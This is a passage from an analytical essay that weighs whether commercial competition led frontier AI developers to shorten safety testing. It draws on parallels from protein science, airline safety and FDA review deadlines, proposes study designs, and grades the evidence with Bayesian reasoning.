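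AI developers would have some reason to hurry even without rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, splits the incentive to race into three parts: a preference for earlier gains over later ones, a shared danger whose full harm no developer bears, and the contest for the prize. Only the contest requires competitors. A monopolist would still want its money soon and would still put the public at risk, so competition can't explain the whole gap between what companies do and what would be best for society.

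The evidence also comes from fewer people than it seems to. The best-known complaints about testing appeared in two newspaper stories, one in the Washington Post in 2024 and one in the Financial Times in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, cites both to show that some teams had only hours or days to consider results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis, also cites the Post's story. A claim repeated in several places may therefore come from the same few anonymous employees. Some witnesses are also counted twice. William Saunders, for example, appears among both the critics of OpenAI's testing and the staff who resigned.

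### What else could explain the changes

Several explanations fit shorter tests and looser policies. They differ in what else we should see.

| Main cause | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Commercial competition | Tests shrink when a rival is close or about to launch, and grow again when the lead widens |
| Better testing methods | Tests shrink steadily whatever rivals do, and developers miss no more dangers than before |
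| Smaller steps between models | A big new model gets a long test even in a close race |
| Harder science | Promises get vaguer where measurement has failed, including at developers with no rivals |
| Politics | Changes follow elections, laws and government contracts, even at developers with few sales |
| Particular leaders | Caution differs between equally pressed companies and changes when their leaders do |
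| Shortage of money | Caution falls when cash runs low, even if no rival is near |
| Legal risk | Written promises weaken once they become enforceable, but practice stays the same |

Two 2026 papers strengthen the case for better methods. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* shows how well a few benchmark scores predict the rest. For GPT-4.1, one score predicted the others with a typical error of about 15%, and ten scores reduced the error to about 5%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how a developer can replay real conversations with a new model, estimate how often it will misbehave, and check the estimate after release.

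A developer with these tools can learn more in a week than it could in 2023. But both papers came out in mid-2026, so they don't explain why testers had a week in 2024, unless OpenAI already had similar unpublished methods.

Developers also have a technical reason to give outside testers little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model may change significantly in the last 20 business days before release, so testers who start earlier may examine a model quite different from the one customers get. The same paper says that short tests help developers meet release deadlines. Both reasons can apply to the same release, and the length of the test doesn't show which one led the developer to choose it.

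Other measures of care have moved in opposite directions. *AISPA* (2026) counted the protections for users in system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. The count rose across successive models from 26 to 81 at Anthropic, from 25 to 83 at OpenAI and from 5 to 21 at xAI. But *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) estimated that the share of chatbots' medical answers with a disclaimer fell by about 8 percentage points a year. Its statistics imply that this estimate comes from a line fitted to only four yearly points.

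If competition reduced every kind of caution, both disclaimers and protective instructions should have declined, but protective instructions increased. Commercial pressure could still explain both changes, because disclaimers annoy customers and protective instructions help a company avoid bad publicity. However, since this explanation could account for either a rise or a fall in caution, it is hard to test.

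### Better evidence from other fields

#### Scientists who fear being second

The clearest study of competition and quality is *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), which examines scientists who work out the shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

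Scientists were over 60% more likely to race each other to work on the more promising proteins. They finished work on these proteins about two and a half months sooner, and its quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. These differences alone are weak evidence that racing lowered quality, because promising proteins might be harder to work on.

Hill and Stein therefore looked at scientists who had less reason to race, in publicly funded groups whose mission was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for everyone else. If the work on promising proteins was poor because those proteins were difficult, these groups should have had the same trouble with them.

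The regression results imply a quality gap of about 0.65 standard deviations among ordinary scientists and 0.26 among the publicly funded groups. The difference, 0.39, is the estimated effect of competition, so about 40% of the original gap might have had another cause. The true effect could be larger, since the publicly funded scientists may have cared a little about being first.

A survey experiment supported the result. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told a random subset that another team was very probably working on the same thing. That group planned to finish in 11 months, about a third less than the 17 months the others planned, but scored only 3.4% lower on an index of the checks they would do. The effect on time also appeared in every other field surveyed.

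This is good evidence that fear of a rival can make skilled people hurry and do worse work. It also suggests that time is a poor measure of care, because people under pressure can cut delays before they cut checks. If AI testers behave similarly, testing time might fall a lot while the quality of the tests falls much less.

Hill and Stein set out two conditions that determine how far the result applies to AI: losing a race must hurt the loser, and more time must improve the work. The second holds for AI as long as testers keep finding new dangers. The first is less certain, because a developer that falls behind may catch up. But the penalty doesn't have to be total. Their earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that scientists who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. A late developer can lose customers and investors, which may well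 be worse. Mistakes are also more serious in AI, since another team can usually redo a poor protein structure for about $120,000.

#### Airlines with thin profits

Safety in aviation gives researchers something to count. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Her model treats accidents as rare random events whose expected number is

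*N* = *D* × e^(*a* + *bM* + …)

where *D* is the number of flights, *M* is the airline's operating profit margin in the previous year, and the remaining terms cover such things as flight length and the year. She used the previous year's profit because an accident can itself reduce profits.

Rose estimated *b* at about −0.97. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, one standard deviation in her data, could therefore expect about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The link was stronger when she compared each airline with itself in other years, which makes it unlikely that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

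The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in Rose's sample, and there was no clear effect among the largest. She suggested that large airlines might find money more easily or face closer inspection. Anthropic has large cash reserves, so it resembles a large airline in the first respect. But no inspectorate watches AI developers as closely as the Federal Aviation Administration watches airlines. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also argues that many AI companies are start-ups with enormous losses, so the need to survive adds to the pressure from rivals.

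Rose's study is about lack of money rather than competition. Her data allow one rough test of competition, because the United States deregulated airlines in 1978 and new ones entered the market. She found no rise in accident risk afterwards. This counts against the idea that more competition always makes an industry less safe, although federal safety rules stayed in force and better technology could have hidden a small effect.

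Later work found a more complicated link with profit. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An airline just short of its target may be the most tempted to cut spending on safety. If the same is true of AI developers, risk could be highest when a company is close to a sales goal, and a study that only compared rich developers with poor ones would miss this.

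#### Drug reviews that end on time

OpenAI's testers complained that leaders had set the launch date before testing began. The nearest parallel is a 1992 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for reviewing new drugs. If the agency missed too many, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined the effects of these deadlines in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*.

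Approvals clustered just before the deadline. For urgent drugs with a six-month limit, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and almost twelve times as likely as in the eighth. This peak did not exist before the law. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new warning of the most serious kind, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. If 5% of other drugs received such a warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of the drugs approved in those two months did too.

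Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They found errors in the data and argued that the study had left out obvious alternative causes. In their reanalysis, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

An earlier version of the research had similar problems. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported the same pattern, and the FDA found mistakes in it. Carpenter acknowledged them but stood by the conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports the corrected figures, in which 15% of 88 last-minute drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could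 change the result a lot.

The evidence that drug decisions pile up before deadlines is therefore strong, but whether this causes harm is disputed. Even undisputed harm would only show the effect of a deadline, which could come from a law or a scheduled event as well as a rival's launch. Selection could also explain the harm, because difficult drugs take longer to review and so may reach the deadline more often and cause more trouble later, whether or not anyone rushed. In AI, selection could bias the results the other way, because a developer that finds something alarming will keep testing. The most dangerous models would then have the longest tests, which would make long tests look harmful.

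Unofficial deadlines can matter. A 2021 Cato Institute research brief describes surges of drug approvals at the ends of months and years, and estimates the implied loss at roughly $1.2 billion to $8 billion a year.

### Studies that could test AI developers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how a rival's launch affects testing at a frontier developer. The closest is a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Players were paired and repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half but raised their own risk of a setback.

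The researchers had predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players did not. A later, unplanned analysis found that a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were 80 to 90% higher when the opponent had just done so. Players also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, but only if both had played safely in the previous round, and this result was statistically significant in just one of two versions of the analysis. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show the effect of competition itself. Fernández Domingos and Han say that direct empirical evidence remains limited.

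#### Testing around a rival's launch

A researcher could collect the testing time for every major model and fit

*T* = *a* + *bR* + *cS*

where *T* is the days of testing, *a* is that developer's usual time, *S* is how much the model improves on the last one, and *R* is 1 if a rival has just launched a comparable model and 0 otherwise. If *b* came out at −6, a rival's launch would go with six fewer days of testing for a model of the same size of improvement.

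Launch dates are easy to find. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists 47 releases, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists 36. There may also be enough launches to study. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that eight leading developers each typically advanced on benchmarks every 2.6 to 4.75 months. If every advance were a release, the eight together would produce about 60 to 110 releases in three years.

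If testing times have a standard deviation of two weeks and half of the releases follow a rival's launch, the study would need 90 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.2 weeks. If only OpenAI and Anthropic supplied data, it would have about 28 releases and could reliably detect only an effect of 2.1 weeks or more. Some tests have lasted only a week or two, so a study that small might not detect any effect.

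Researchers lack data on testing times. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release. If every system card included that figure, researchers could start testing whether competition is the cause within a year or two.

Developers also choose their own launch dates, and may hurry to launch *before* a rival. Comparing the planned length of each test with its actual length would be a better method. A developer could give its test plan to an outside evaluator when training begins, and the evaluator could later record every change and the reason for it. If a plan were cut from four weeks to one in the week a rival announced a launch, it would be hard to attribute the cut to automation.

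#### Developers with less to sell

Hill and Stein's method needs a comparison group that does similar work with less reason to race. The AI industry has no good equivalent. A government laboratory or a nonprofit could be one if it trained models near the frontier. Google earns most of its money from other products, so it may depend less on AI sales than Anthropic does, but it has a search business to defend. Ilya Sutskever's start-up might be a useful comparison if it has less to sell, but it still needs investors.

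Only one rough comparison has been made, among models that anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly its developer documented it. Who developed the model mattered much more. This slightly favours explanations based on company habits and leaders over those based on market success. But downloads of a free model aren't sales, and a popular model doesn't necessarily face more competition than an obscure one.

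Timing could also help show whether competition is the cause. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. Researchers could check whether these changes cluster after a competitor's release or after a new law.

#### Internal records and surveys

Lawsuits and securities filings can reveal what a company's leaders wrote before they knew the outcome. The most useful record would be a test plan followed by a message shortening it and giving the reason. Competition is the likely cause if the stated reason is a rival's launch, but probably not if it is that a new tool finished the work early.

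Lawyers look for the most damaging messages, so a single message may be unrepresentative. Researchers would need the records for every release in a given period, including releases where someone proposed a shorter test and the leaders refused. Prospectuses are also limited as evidence because they describe risks in general terms and rarely explain individual decisions.

A survey experiment would be much easier and would not need any company's permission. Researchers could describe an imaginary model to people who test AI models, tell a randomly chosen half that a competitor will launch in two weeks, and ask everyone which checks they would do and how long they would spend. However, this would only measure what testers say they would do, and executives often make these decisions.

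### How far the evidence should move a reader

Bayes' rule is a way to combine weak pieces of evidence. A reader starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. All the numbers here are invented.

Reliable evidence can still be weak if other explanations also predict it. For example, a reader might think there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that commercial competition substantially reduced developers' caution. The reader might also think shorter tests are 80% likely if this claim is true and 60% likely if it is false, because automation would shorten them anyway. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, so evidence of shorter tests would raise the odds to about 1.3 to 1, or a 57% chance.

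Suppose we have three accounts of competition causing rushed work: one from testers, one from people who resigned and one from a journalist's sources. Each account is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true (60%) as if it is false (20%). If the accounts are independent, these ratios multiply to 27, and a reader who began at 50% reaches 96%. If all three come from the same person, they count as one account, and the reader reaches only 75%.

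In practice the reader won't know. Say there is a 70% chance that the accounts share a source and a 30% chance that they are independent. The probability of seeing all three is then

- 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6³ = 0.485 if the claim is true;
- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2³ = 0.142 if it is false.

The combined ratio is 3.4, hardly more than for a single account. A 30% chance that the accounts are independent helps so little because three independent accounts would almost never all support a false claim, so when three accounts do support one, they nearly always share a source.

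The reader can then add other evidence, for example by assigning a likelihood ratio of 2 to the companies' written clauses about competitors and 0.7 to the pauses of 2026, which count against the claim.

| Starting belief | After three independent accounts | After three that may share a source | All five pieces, accounts independent | All five pieces, source may be shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 77% | 97% | 83% |
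| 20% | 87% | 46% | 90% | 54% |

A sceptic who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that competition is the cause would be nearly convinced by the accounts if they were independent, but undecided if they probably weren't. Finding out where the accounts came from would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than collecting another similar one.

### Grading the evidence

The table grades the main evidence on three qualities. "Directness" is high if the evidence shows a change in caution itself, and low if it only shows a motive. "Independence" is high if the evidence doesn't rely on people or documents that also supply other evidence. "Separation" is high if we would expect different evidence had commercial competition not been the cause.

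| Evidence | Directness | Independence | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in revenue, spending and close rivals | Low | High: accounts and outside measurements | Low |
| Google's "code red" after ChatGPT | Medium: a plan to accept more risk | Medium: one newspaper's report | High: a named rival and close timing |
| Shorter tests at OpenAI | High | Medium: anonymous staff, partly confirmed by OpenAI and METR | Low: automation and smaller steps also fit |
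| Tests that models have saturated | Medium: affects relative caution | High: METR's reviews | Low: a monopolist would have the same problem |
| Clauses about competitors | High for promises, low for practice | High: the companies' own texts | Medium: they mention rivals but not sales |
| End of Anthropic's promise to pause | High for promises | High: policy text and a named executive | Medium: politics and hard science also contributed |
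| Safety team's lack of computing power at OpenAI | High | Medium: several anonymous sources | Low: a boardroom fight also fits |
| Resignations | Low, with a few exceptions | Low: some of the same people criticised the testing | Low |
| Senior staff who stayed and blamed the race | Low | Medium: named people, mostly at one company | Medium: some blame commercial pressure |
| Pauses in 2026 (against the claim) | High | Medium: mostly the companies' own accounts | Low: accidents changed the calculation |
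| Studies of other industries | None for AI | High | High for protein science, lower for airlines and drugs |

Among the evidence about AI, only Google's reaction to ChatGPT rates high for separating competition from other possible causes. Google's models and leaders were much the same in December 2022 as in November, but a rival had released a new product. However, the reports describe the risk Google intended to accept, and outsiders don't know which tests, if any, it dropped before releasing Bard.
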